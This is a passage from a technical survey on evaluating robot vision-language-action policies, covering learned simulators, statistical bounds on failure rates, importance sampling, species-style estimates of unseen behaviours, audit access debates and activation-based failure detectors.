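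The simulator also simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The 8-second limit rules out most household tasks, and testers can use only a limited number of videos because people have to score them. The policies are also no longer current, since *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer generation in July.

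### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

The rank-violation score is the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. Each pair of policies gets a violation of 0 if the simulator ranks them in the right order, and otherwise a violation equal to the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation. Kinds of change are compared the same way.

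Suppose three policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Predicted | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 (with B) |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 (with A) |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, although A's real success rate is 0.20 higher. It correctly ranks C below both. The MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. If the real success rates of A and B had differed by only 0.01, the same mistake would have added almost nothing to the MMRV. That makes sense for someone who wants to choose a good policy, because B would be nearly as good as A.

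MMRV and correlation are not enough for someone who wants to know how often a robot fails. If the simulator had predicted success rates of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, the MMRV would be 0 and the correlation would be 1, both perfect scores, because each prediction is exactly a tenth of the real rate. But policy A's predicted failure rate would be 92%, when its real failure rate is 20%.

The Veo simulator ranked policies well but predicted success rates that were too low. Other learned simulators predict rates that are too high, including both of those compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026). A tester therefore can't know in advance whether the real rate will be higher or lower than the simulated one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank an unfamiliar one that gets into new situations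 or exploits an error in the simulation.

### Simulators that imagine success

Studies of learned simulators from 2026 often report higher correlations than the Veo study. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six policies each ran in the same 90 real sessions, and the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. But that simulator received each session's first image and full sequence of actions, so it only had to predict what those actions would do. The Veo simulator also had to generate images good enough for the policy to choose its next actions from.

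Learned simulators commonly make the error of showing a failed action as a success. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this "interaction hallucination" and gives an example in which a gripper misses an object, but the video shows the object rising with it. Most robot recordings used for training show successful attempts, so a simulator may learn that an object usually rises when the gripper does.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for this error on a real arm that moves a cup. They altered successful sequences of movements, ran them on the arm and kept 30 that failed. A simulator trained further on successes alone predicted an ending closer to success for 27 of the 30. Two versions also trained on confirmed failures did so for 10 and 12. This is a large improvement, but a simulator that misses at least a third of the failures is still a poor tool for finding them.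 In a separate simulated test, training on failures also increased the share of successful runs that the model marked as failures, from 31% to 38%.

A simulator can also predict the right number of failures but at the wrong stages of the task. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven learned simulators with RoboTwin, an ordinary physics simulator. The best of them had a correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin on policies' success rates, but only 0.052 on the stage at which policies failed. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin runs. In one learned simulator, that figure was 6% and the policy failed mostly while placing blocks, which would have led a developer to try to fix the wrong movement.

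Zhang and colleagues also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply between the two. Across the seven learned simulators, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. In RoboTwin, turning a bottle 20 degrees further cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the learned simulators predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Such simulators would be of little use in a search like DeepJanus's, which looks for the frontier between success and failure. RoboTwin has flaws too, as Zhou and colleagues found when they saw the can fly out of the basket in that benchmark.

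Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 short clips of simulated video, which they joined into episodes of about 20 to 30 clips each. How well a simulator predicted real outcomes depended mostly on whether its video stayed consistent with the robot's actions over a long run, and less on how realistic it looked at first.

Testers can also use a learned simulator to search for specific bad outcomes. *StressDream* (2026) steers the simulated video towards an outcome described in words, such as candies spilling from a bag. If the outcome is implausible under the simulator's learned model, for instance because the bag is closed, the method doesn't produce it. Steering could uncover failures that ordinary runs rarely show, but the plausibility of an outcome still depends on what the simulator has learned.

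### Predicting trouble from a single picture

An earlier method, *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), does not simulate the robot's movements. It takes pictures from the start of ordinary runs and uses an image editor to change one thing, such as the lighting or the height of the table. It then compares the policy's activations for each edited picture with those for ordinary pictures to measure how unfamiliar the edited picture is to the policy.

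Majumdar and colleagues' two policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary scenes, so the researchers set the threshold for "unfamiliar" such that about 35% of ordinary pictures count as unfamiliar. If 90 of 100 edited pictures count as unfamiliar, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would affect one policy far more than having a person stand close to the table. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the policy had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many places. The person made little difference.

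Over twelve kinds of change and more than 500 real trials, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. With about 20 real trials per change, even perfect predictions would be off by up to about 0.09 on average by chance, so 0.10 is about the smallest error this experiment could show.

This takes much less computation than generating a video for every test, but it needs the policy's activations, so it isn't a black-box method. It also can't show what the robot does: it might predict trouble in the scene with the red block, but a tester would not learn that the gripper touches the person's hand. Neither this method nor a video simulator that starts from a picture can detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a bowl that is heavier than it looks.

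### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

A tester who can afford some real trials can use them to correct a simulator's average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The tester draws many scenes at random, simulates them all, and picks some at random to run on the real robot too. The estimate is

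estimated real score = average simulated score in all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes.

Suppose the bowl arm succeeds in 55% of 760 simulated scenes. The tester runs 60 of these scenes on the real arm, which succeeds in 70% of them. The simulated arm succeeded in 60% of the same 60, so the simulator underestimated the success rate by 10 points. Adding those 10 points to 55% gives an estimate of 65% for the real arm across all 760 scenes. This is lower than the 70% from the real trials alone because the 60 scenes seem to have been easier than average, which the tester knows only from the simulations.

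The correction is uncertain, and running more simulations can't remove that uncertainty. The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If both sets of scores have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their differences is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues used the method to estimate how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. Complete success scored 1, and steps such as a good grasp earned partial credit. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects in the paired set and 700 more in simulation, the 90% confidence interval (a range calculated to contain the true average at least 90% of the time) was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the 60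 real scores alone.

Adding simulation made the uncertainty interval only 14% narrower, but uncertainty shrinks slowly as trials accumulate. Getting the same width without simulation would have required roughly 80 objects instead of 60, so the method reduced the number of real trials by over 25%. Each object needed five real rollouts, so even the reduced test took 300 rollouts.

For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. Without the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations no longer helped. A tester should therefore run a small paired set first and check the correlation before running thousands of simulations.

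The method can be used with more than one kind of simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a closely related estimator with scenes built by 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a real place from photographs. It calculates separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average and adds them. Badithela and colleagues had also tried this approach and found that it needs more simulations to produce an interval of the same width.

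The guarantee holds only for scenes drawn at random from the operating distribution, not for scenes chosen by a search for failures. The correction also applies only to the average success rate. Ten false alarms and ten missed failures cancel out, so the correction is zero and the success rate is right, even though the simulator was wrong in 20 scenes. A tester who wants to know whether a particular failure is real still has to set up that scene on the robot. Some simulated successes are worth testing too, because Sohail and colleagues' rover failed in nearly half of the cases that had succeeded in simulation.

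## What do the tests say about behaviour nobody has seen?

A tester can use rollouts to support three different claims: that a robot can fail in a particular way, that it fails at a particular rate, and that it cannot fail in any other way.

One rollout is enough to show that a failure can happen. In the bowl session, for example, the arm put the bowl down where the missing plate used to be. The tester still has to rule out a mistake by the test oracle, a fault in the equipment and, in simulation, an error in the simulator. But it doesn't matter how the tester came up with the scenario, so improvised tests and automated searches are well suited to finding failures.

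To claim that the arm fails in fewer than 1% of runs, the tester needs many rollouts, and how the tester chooses them matters a great deal.

Tests can reveal ways the arm fails, but no number of them can show that it has no others, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out about software in 1970. The test suites for finite-state machines come with a guarantee, but only if the robot has no more states than the tester assumed. A more modest aim is to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new.

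### How much do 300 clean runs prove?

Suppose the bowl arm fails with probability p in each rollout, and no rollout affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. For 300 rollouts, that chance is 74% if p is 0.1%, but about one in five million if p is 5%. A tester who has seen 300 successes can therefore rule out high failure rates. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

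(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n. The times in this table assume 2.4 minutes per run, as in the real-world OpenVLA evaluation:

| Successes in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 12 hours |
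| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 days |

To show that the arm fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 successes in a row. If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,400 runs in total.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) makes such a belief explicit by treating every success rate as equally likely before the first rollout. Under that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which for 300 runs is almost the same as the original limit.

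When some runs fail, the tester can extend the same reasoning with the *Clopper–Pearson* limit, which is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. One failure in 300 runs gives a limit of about 1.6%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method to buyers who receive a vendor's policy without its code.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. One policy that GS and colleagues tested, which controls a simulated four-legged robot, failed its task in only 1.5% of runs but broke its safety limit in 99.8%. For another policy, trained to respect safety limits, they tried several limits on the same task. Raising the permitted safety cost from 25 to 100 lowered the average upper bound on its failure rate from 80% to 3% in one set of noise conditions.

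### Are the runs independent?

The formula treats every rollout as an independent trial, as robotics researchers usually do. Resetting and rearranging the scene before each rollout helps, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that results can still depend on one another when rollouts share a set-up or an operator, or when the robot operates continuously.

Suppose the tester visits ten randomly chosen kitchens and runs the arm 30 times in each without a failure. If success depends entirely on the kitchen, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the upper limit on the share of kitchens where the arm fails is 26%. The tester would have learned more from one run in each of 300 kitchens.

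The trials must also be drawn from the operating distribution, the range of conditions the robot meets in real use. Badithela and colleagues define a policy's performance as its average over scenes drawn from such a distribution. Three hundred runs without a failure on a tidy bench at noon support a claim only about those conditions. Nobody has a complete list of kitchens, lamps and diners to draw from, but a tester could approximate one by photographing real kitchens at random times of day and rebuilding the scenes.

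### Why can't a search measure the failure rate?

A search for failures deliberately tests a different mix of scenes from the one a robot meets in operation. In experiments by Kanwal and colleagues, GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 64.4% of random scenes but in only 34.7% of those chosen with a surrogate model. Only the choice of scenes had changed, although they write that the success rate "dropped".

Even 64.4% doesn't predict how the policy would do for a user, whose kitchen might be full of spoons and have no eggplants.

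A search can also make a robot look better than it is. Suppose a surrogate for the bowl arm wrongly predicts that failures lie on the right side of the bench, and the search runs 300 tests there. All 300 succeed, because the glare is on the left. The 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, yet the arm could fail every time the plate is on the left.

### Correcting the estimate with weights

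If the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each scenario, they can use *importance sampling* to correct the estimate. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in use / probability that the search chooses it.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. For example, suppose glare falls on the plate in 2% of real uses, but a search gives it a 50% chance in each test. After 200 runs, the results are:

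| | Probability in use | Probability in tests | Weight | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 100 | 60 | 2.40 |
| No glare | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 100 | 1 | 1.96 |

The arm failed in 61 of the 200 runs (30.5%). The weighted failures add up to 4.36, and dividing by 200 gives an estimated failure rate in use of 2.2%.

Nearly half of that estimate comes from the single failure without glare. If that run had succeeded, the estimate would have been 1.2%. The tester should therefore run more tests without glare, although they rarely fail. The estimate also assumes that glare occurs in 2% of uses, a figure somebody had to measure or guess. If glare occurs in 10% of uses, the same results give a failure rate of 6.9%.

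*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used this method on learned agents and notes that the estimate is correct on average whichever scenarios the search prefers. For this to hold, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) states that the search must have some chance of choosing every scenario in which the system could fail. If the search never tries a scenario, weighting the other results can't make up for the missing one.

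Kanwal and colleagues' search would be hard to correct in this way because each choice of scene depends on every earlier result. A tester would have to work out how likely the program was to choose each scene at that point in the session.

A simpler solution is to draw tests from a mixture of two distributions. Each test has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the operating distribution, and otherwise comes from a distribution that favours likely failures. Every scenario that can occur in use can then be selected, and no weight can exceed 10. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such a mixture for a Go2, a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 simulated runs. With ordinary random tests, finding 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. If the real robot failed at the same rate, 50 tests on it would show no failure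 98% of the time.

Weighted results aren't just successes and failures, so the Clopper–Pearson limit doesn't apply to them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proves a replacement that holds for any finite number of runs, provided the weights have a maximum. The limit on the failure rate is tighter when most tests chosen using the surrogate are in places where the robot actually fails, and looser when the maximum weight is large.

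*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* proves that when a robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails in the same scene, sampling scenes in proportion to the square root of their failure probability gives the most precise estimate. A program can do this by drawing a scene from the operating distribution and keeping it with a probability equal to that square root. It would keep every scene where the robot always fails, half of those where it fails 25% of the time, and a tenth of those where it fails 1% of the time. This favours likely failures less strongly than a search for the worst failures would, and it works only as well as the surrogate predicts failure. If the surrogate wrongly gives a scene no chance of failure, the program will never test it.

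Weights become harder to use when the search changes something at every step of a run, such as the noise in each camera picture, because the run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the run has a weight of almost 14,000 and can outweigh all the others. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say that existing methods don't scale to long sequences of decisions. Their method adjusts its choices to the system's current state, and on four test systems it was more accurate than plain random sampling and older forms of importance sampling.

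### Counting behaviours like species

A failure rate doesn't show how many kinds of failure a tester has missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each test as an insect and the behaviour it produces as the insect's species.

Böhme's main idea is that the rare species in a sample carry most of the information about those still missing. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the species that appeared exactly once:

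chance that the next test shows a new kind = number of kinds seen once / number of tests.

This works because any test in a set of 1,000 can be treated as if it were run after the other 999. Its behaviour would then have been new only if that kind appeared once in the set. If five kinds appeared once, five of the 1,000 tests would have shown something new, so the chance that another random test will do so is about 0.5%.

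For the bowl arm, these kinds might include "dropped the bowl", "froze" and "picked up the cup". Suppose the tester watches the same 1,000 videos again and splits the kinds more finely, for instance by whether the arm dropped the bowl while lifting, carrying or lowering it. Now 20 kinds appear only once, and the estimate rises to 2%.

| | Broad kinds | Narrow kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen once | 5 | 20 |
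| Kinds seen twice | 4 | 10 |
| Chance that the next test shows a new kind | 0.5% | 2% |
| Average wait for a new kind | 200 tests | 50 tests |
| Estimated number of kinds still unseen | 3 | 20 |

The last row uses Chao1, another formula from ecology. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides the result by double the number of kinds seen twice.

The robot is the same in both columns, so the 0.5% depends on the list of kinds as well as on the robot. Both estimates can be right, because they refer to different lists. A tester who used only the kinds "success" and "failure", and had seen plenty of each, would get a useless estimate of zero. A tester should therefore publish the list of kinds with the estimate, and choose distinctions that would change what somebody does about a failure. Chance could also easily have halved or doubled the 0.5%, because only five kinds were seen once.

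The Good-Turing estimate can support conclusions about unseen behaviour even when similar scenarios lead to different behaviour, because it relies on random sampling. That is useful for robots, which can start to fail after a very small change in the scene. Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, while software can behave completely differently on the next input. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) replies that the newer statistical tools don't assume smoothness.

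But the reply covers only the total probability of unseen kinds of behaviour. One of them could still occur once in a million runs and injure someone. Böhme concedes that it is easy to write a program with such a hidden branch but answers that typical programs don't have one, though nobody has shown the same for robot policies.

The estimate also covers only behaviour that someone or something recognises, so it leaves out a knocked-over glass if the test oracle checks only the bowl.

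### Several surprises in one run

A single rollout can show several new kinds of behaviour. The arm might knock over a glass, drag its gripper through the water and then freeze. The Good-Turing formula counts three kinds, although only one test showed anything new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first test of a program reaches 23 pieces of code. The formula then gives a probability of 23, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

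They count the tests that contain at least one kind seen only once, and divide that number by the total number of tests. If the 20 narrow kinds in the bowl example all came from eight rollouts, the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.8%. In random tests of eight programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the original formula's. A tester who waited for the original estimate to fall below a chosen limit would have wasted about seven times as much testing time as one who used the new estimate.

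Most new behaviour is harmless, so even the better estimate is far higher than the chance of a new bug. In four programs with known bugs, its average error was between about 40 and 350 times the true chance. The estimate is therefore a cautious upper limit as long as the tests are random, but a poor prediction of how many failures remain.

### When the search learns as it goes

Böhme's main example in *STADS* is a week-long run of AFL on software that reads image files. AFL randomly changes inputs and keeps those that reach new code. Each distinct route through the code counted as a species. After 24 hours AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs. It had taken 95 routes exactly once and 42 routes exactly twice, so the Chao1 formula gave an estimate of about 107 undiscovered routes. Over the next six days AFL found roughly 300 more.

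Chao1 tends to give a minimum, which may explain part of the gap. But AFL also got better at finding new routes. When it keeps an input that reaches new code, later inputs start from that input and are more likely to reach the code beyond. The earlier tests came from a less effective search, so they make new behaviour look rarer than it now is.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random tests substantially underestimate the risk when the search adapts, a problem they call *adaptive bias*. An engineer who stops once the estimate looks low enough might need to test for orders of magnitude longer.

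"Greybox" searches, such as AFL, use information about the code. A search for robot failures that uses only videos can still have the same problem, because once its surrogate has learned that glare causes failures, the search is more likely to find related ones than it was at the start.

The 2021 paper proposed two corrected estimators, which Lee and Böhme later tested on eight programs. The estimator that counts only kinds found since the last useful input was typically about 2,600 times too low. The one that makes a separate estimate for each starting input was about 70 times too high, and Lee and Böhme's improved version of it was still about 33 times too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but an estimate 33 times too high isn't much help in deciding when to stop testing.

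Some researchers suspect that the bias becomes negligible late in a search, when the number of kinds seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. AFL hadn't reached that point after 24 hours, when it had found 95 kinds once and 42 twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this idea by comparing adaptive searches with random ones, and by using artificial programs in which they know how much there is to find. They allow that the bias may grow again later.

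A robot tester can avoid the problem by keeping the search separate from the estimate, so that even a heavily biased search doesn't invalidate the estimate. When the search ends, the tester fixes the list of known kinds of behaviour and then runs 300 scenarios drawn at random from the operating distribution, which would take 12 hours on a real arm. If none of them shows a kind that isn't on the list, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of scenarios in use would show a new kind. Lee and Böhme checked their own estimates in a similar way, by running more random tests and counting how many reached something new.

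### Factors nobody varied

All these estimates apply only to scenarios that the tester's procedure could produce. Böhme makes the same point about AFL, whose results cover only the inputs it can generate. Kanwal and colleagues' program never moves the lamp, so we could learn nothing about glare even from 30,000 successes in a row, and weighting the results could not correct for that.

The surroundings can also change after the tests. GS and colleagues ran the four-legged robot's safety-trained policy 10,000 times without noise. It failed in 0.8% of runs, which let them put an upper limit of 1.0% on its failure rate. When they added the lower of two levels of random noise to its sensor readings, it failed in 91% of runs. The 1.0% limit was correct for a robot with clean sensors, but a buyer whose sensors get dirty would need the failure rate with noise.

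An updated policy needs new tests, not just reruns of old failures, because an update can cause failures in scenes where the robot used to succeed, as π0.5's extra training did. Even a difference as large as 60% versus 70% in overall success rate takes about 356 independent trials per policy to detect, according to *Physical AI*. If a company updates its robot every month, testers can't finish 30,000 real rollouts on one arm before the next version arrives.

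Repeated exploration in real surroundings can expose a robot to factors that nobody thought to vary. In a home kitchen, the light, the clutter, the table height and the dog's behaviour all change without a tester having to list them. When a run goes wrong, the tester can find the cause and add it to the factors that the search varies.

The tester can estimate how much is left to find by treating each kitchen as one test. Suppose the tester tests the arm in 50 randomly chosen kitchens, and six of them each reveal a cause of failure that appears in no other. The chance that the next kitchen reveals a new cause is then about 6/50, or 12%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of homes, seasons and users in the sample, and it assumes that the tester notices each failure and identifies its cause.

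Kanwal and colleagues tested only in simulation because they consider large searches for failures on real robots impractical at present, given the cost, the work of resetting scenes, the safety risks and the hardware limits. To bring the 12% below 1%, the arm would have to visit 300 more kitchens without revealing anything new. At one kitchen a day, that would take most of a year, and the policy could not change in that time. Companies could instead collect failures from robots already in use, which is cheaper, but some customers would then discover the failures before the companies did.

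## What does access to the internals add?

When the plate is missing, the bowl arm puts its bowl down in the usual place. The policy may not detect that the plate is gone, or it may detect this but never have learned to respond. It would be hard to tell these explanations apart with more rollouts, because the arm moves the same way under both. A detection failure calls for better vision, while a failure to respond calls for training examples of stopping or waiting. Someone who could read the policy's activations during a run could look for signs that it had detected the plate's absence.

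### The case for testing from outside

A test from outside covers the whole robot. Glare, a loose camera mount, a worn gripper and the software between the network and the motors can all affect whether the bowl reaches the plate, and none of them is in the weights. The stray text in the LIBERO-Plus instructions came from the program that ran the tests, so researchers could have studied the policies' weights without finding it.

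The same tests also work on any architecture. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI audits, gives this as one reason why auditors should have at least black-box access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a robot, whose behaviour can change when somebody moves a lamp. But a test on the real arm measures the behaviour the user cares about, whereas a finding about activations still has to be connected to that behaviour. Outside researchers and users also often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

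A well-chosen intervention can even show what a policy relies on, as the blank-instruction test did. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran that test on five VLAs, with these success rates in percent on two groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Policy | Object, correct instruction | Object, blank | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
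| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | – | – |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Goal tasks drops sharply here, although Fei and colleagues had reported no large fall. The table also shows that policies with similar ordinary scores rely on the words to very different degrees. On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction, while SmolVLA cannot succeed without one. A buyer could find this out without knowing how either network is built. In another outside test, which took even less work, Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

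### The case against relying on it

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than checking a system's inputs and outputs. In 2021, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave checking inputs and outputs as an example. The paper calls Google's claim unsubstantiated.

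Their main argument is that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to try, so testers choose the ones they think are relevant, and the results reflect that choice. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the untested inputs, as Moore proved for simple machines. Testing by queries can therefore miss a rare or deliberately hidden trigger.

They also argue that black-box tests are poor at diagnosing faults because the tester can't study the parts of a system separately. If a robot uses one model to interpret the request and other software to move, either could be at fault when the robot wrongly puts a bowl on the napkin. Such tests also give little help with repairs. The developer can train on the failed cases, but this may leave the underlying fault in place, and a developer who knows the tests can fix only the tested cases.

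With white-box access, a tester can calculate *gradients*, which show how to change each pixel of a picture to make a failure more likely, so the tester no longer has to search by guessing. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots began as white-box attacks on open models. Someone testing a closed robot could similarly find difficult scenes with an open VLA and then try them on the robot, though nobody knows how many of the failures would carry over.

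Internals can also provide evidence that a policy lacks some information. If no classifier could tell from the bowl arm's activations whether a plate was in view, the policy could hardly be reacting to the plate. Rollouts can't support that conclusion as directly. However, one classifier's failure to find the information doesn't prove that it isn't there.

Finally, they ask for what they call *outside-the-box* access, meaning training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For example, GRASP Lab's arm tends to pick up marker pens, which is easier to understand if you know how common pens were in its training data.

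Most of this evidence comes from chatbots and image classifiers, but the arguments about diagnosis apply readily to robots too. The promise of stronger guarantees is less convincing because it depends on thoroughly understanding a network's calculations, which Casper and colleagues concede nobody yet knows how to do at scale. For now, testers can't rule out unknown failures in a VLA even if they have its weights.

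Later work has mostly not disputed their conclusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as a minimum and examines when auditors need more. The practical obstacle is getting deeper access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports is still highly limited for leading AI systems and depends on the developer's discretion. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. A robot maker could offer a buyer the same arrangement.

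### Predicting failures from activations

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector, also called SAFE, that uses a VLA's activations during a run to predict whether the run will fail. It passes the activations from the VLA's last layer, just before they become movements, to a second, very small network. One version, the MLP, gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values. The other, the LSTM, keeps a running memory of the steps so far. Both learn from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, and nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

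The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that varies during the run. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold from successful runs and keeps the share of false alarms below a chosen level. This guarantee requires new runs to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An exploratory tester deliberately breaks that condition by changing the scene, for example by moving a lamp.

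The researchers compared SAFE with detectors that use only the policy's proposed actions. Most of these ask for ten actions for the same picture and measure how much they disagree. The measure here is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results, in percent, on tasks that SAFE had not trained on:

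| Policy and simulator | Best action-only detector | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 65.4 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 85.3 | 80.4 | 84.5 |
| π0, LIBERO | 75.2 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 73.7 | 84.8 | 80.1 |

Action-only detectors did best in two of the four settings. The column makes them look better than they would be in practice, because a different one was best in each row and a tester wouldn't know in advance which to use. They also need an interface that returns ten proposed actions on request, which finished products rarely have. SAFE's MLP version also did best on a real robot arm, in a test with 13 tasks.

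Much of SAFE's lead over the action-only detectors probably comes from its training on labelled failures, because the action-only detectors used fixed formulas and learned nothing from failures. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors using π0.5. On unseen tasks, SAFE's MLP version had an AUROC of 89.6%. Another detector that read the same activations, but was not trained on failures, reached 63.4%. That was lower than the 84.3% of the best action-only detector, which was not trained on failures either. A fairer test of what access adds would train an action-only detector on the same labelled failures.

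Simple measurements of movement can predict failure without any access to the internals. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, counted how often a robot's joints reversed direction during a simulated run. The count predicted failure with an AUROC of 93%, 79% and 91% for three policies with different architectures. Jerkiness, by contrast, had an AUROC of 88% for one policy and 41% for another, so knowing the architecture would help a tester choose what to measure. The study is small, with 50 to 100 runs behind each figure, and its policies are simpler than π0 or OpenVLA. Gupta also points out that no measure of movement alone can detect a smooth reach towards the wrong object. Such measures would probably miss the bowl arm's unhesitating delivery to a missing plate.

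Newer detectors make better use of activations. SAFE treats every step of a failed run as part of the failure, including the good steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one. On a real arm, its balanced accuracy on two sets of unseen tasks was 91% and 97%, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE's MLP version. In simulation, it scored 84%, compared with 71% for a vision-language model that watched the video. That model was a fairly weak baseline, a small open model whose verdict counted as "failure" if it flagged a single frame.

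A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle and trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's activations. Within failed runs, the classifier picked out the steps just before the failure with an AUROC of 97%. When they shifted the image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 69%. With a normal image, the classifier raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run, and an operator would soon start ignoring them. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 normal runs in the main experiment.

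### Changing a policy from inside

Reading activations shows what information a network contains. To find out what the information does, researchers change it and watch the robot.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "up", then held them at a fixed value during a run. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" neurons kept active than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm running π0-FAST, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" neurons made the proposed movements smaller. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

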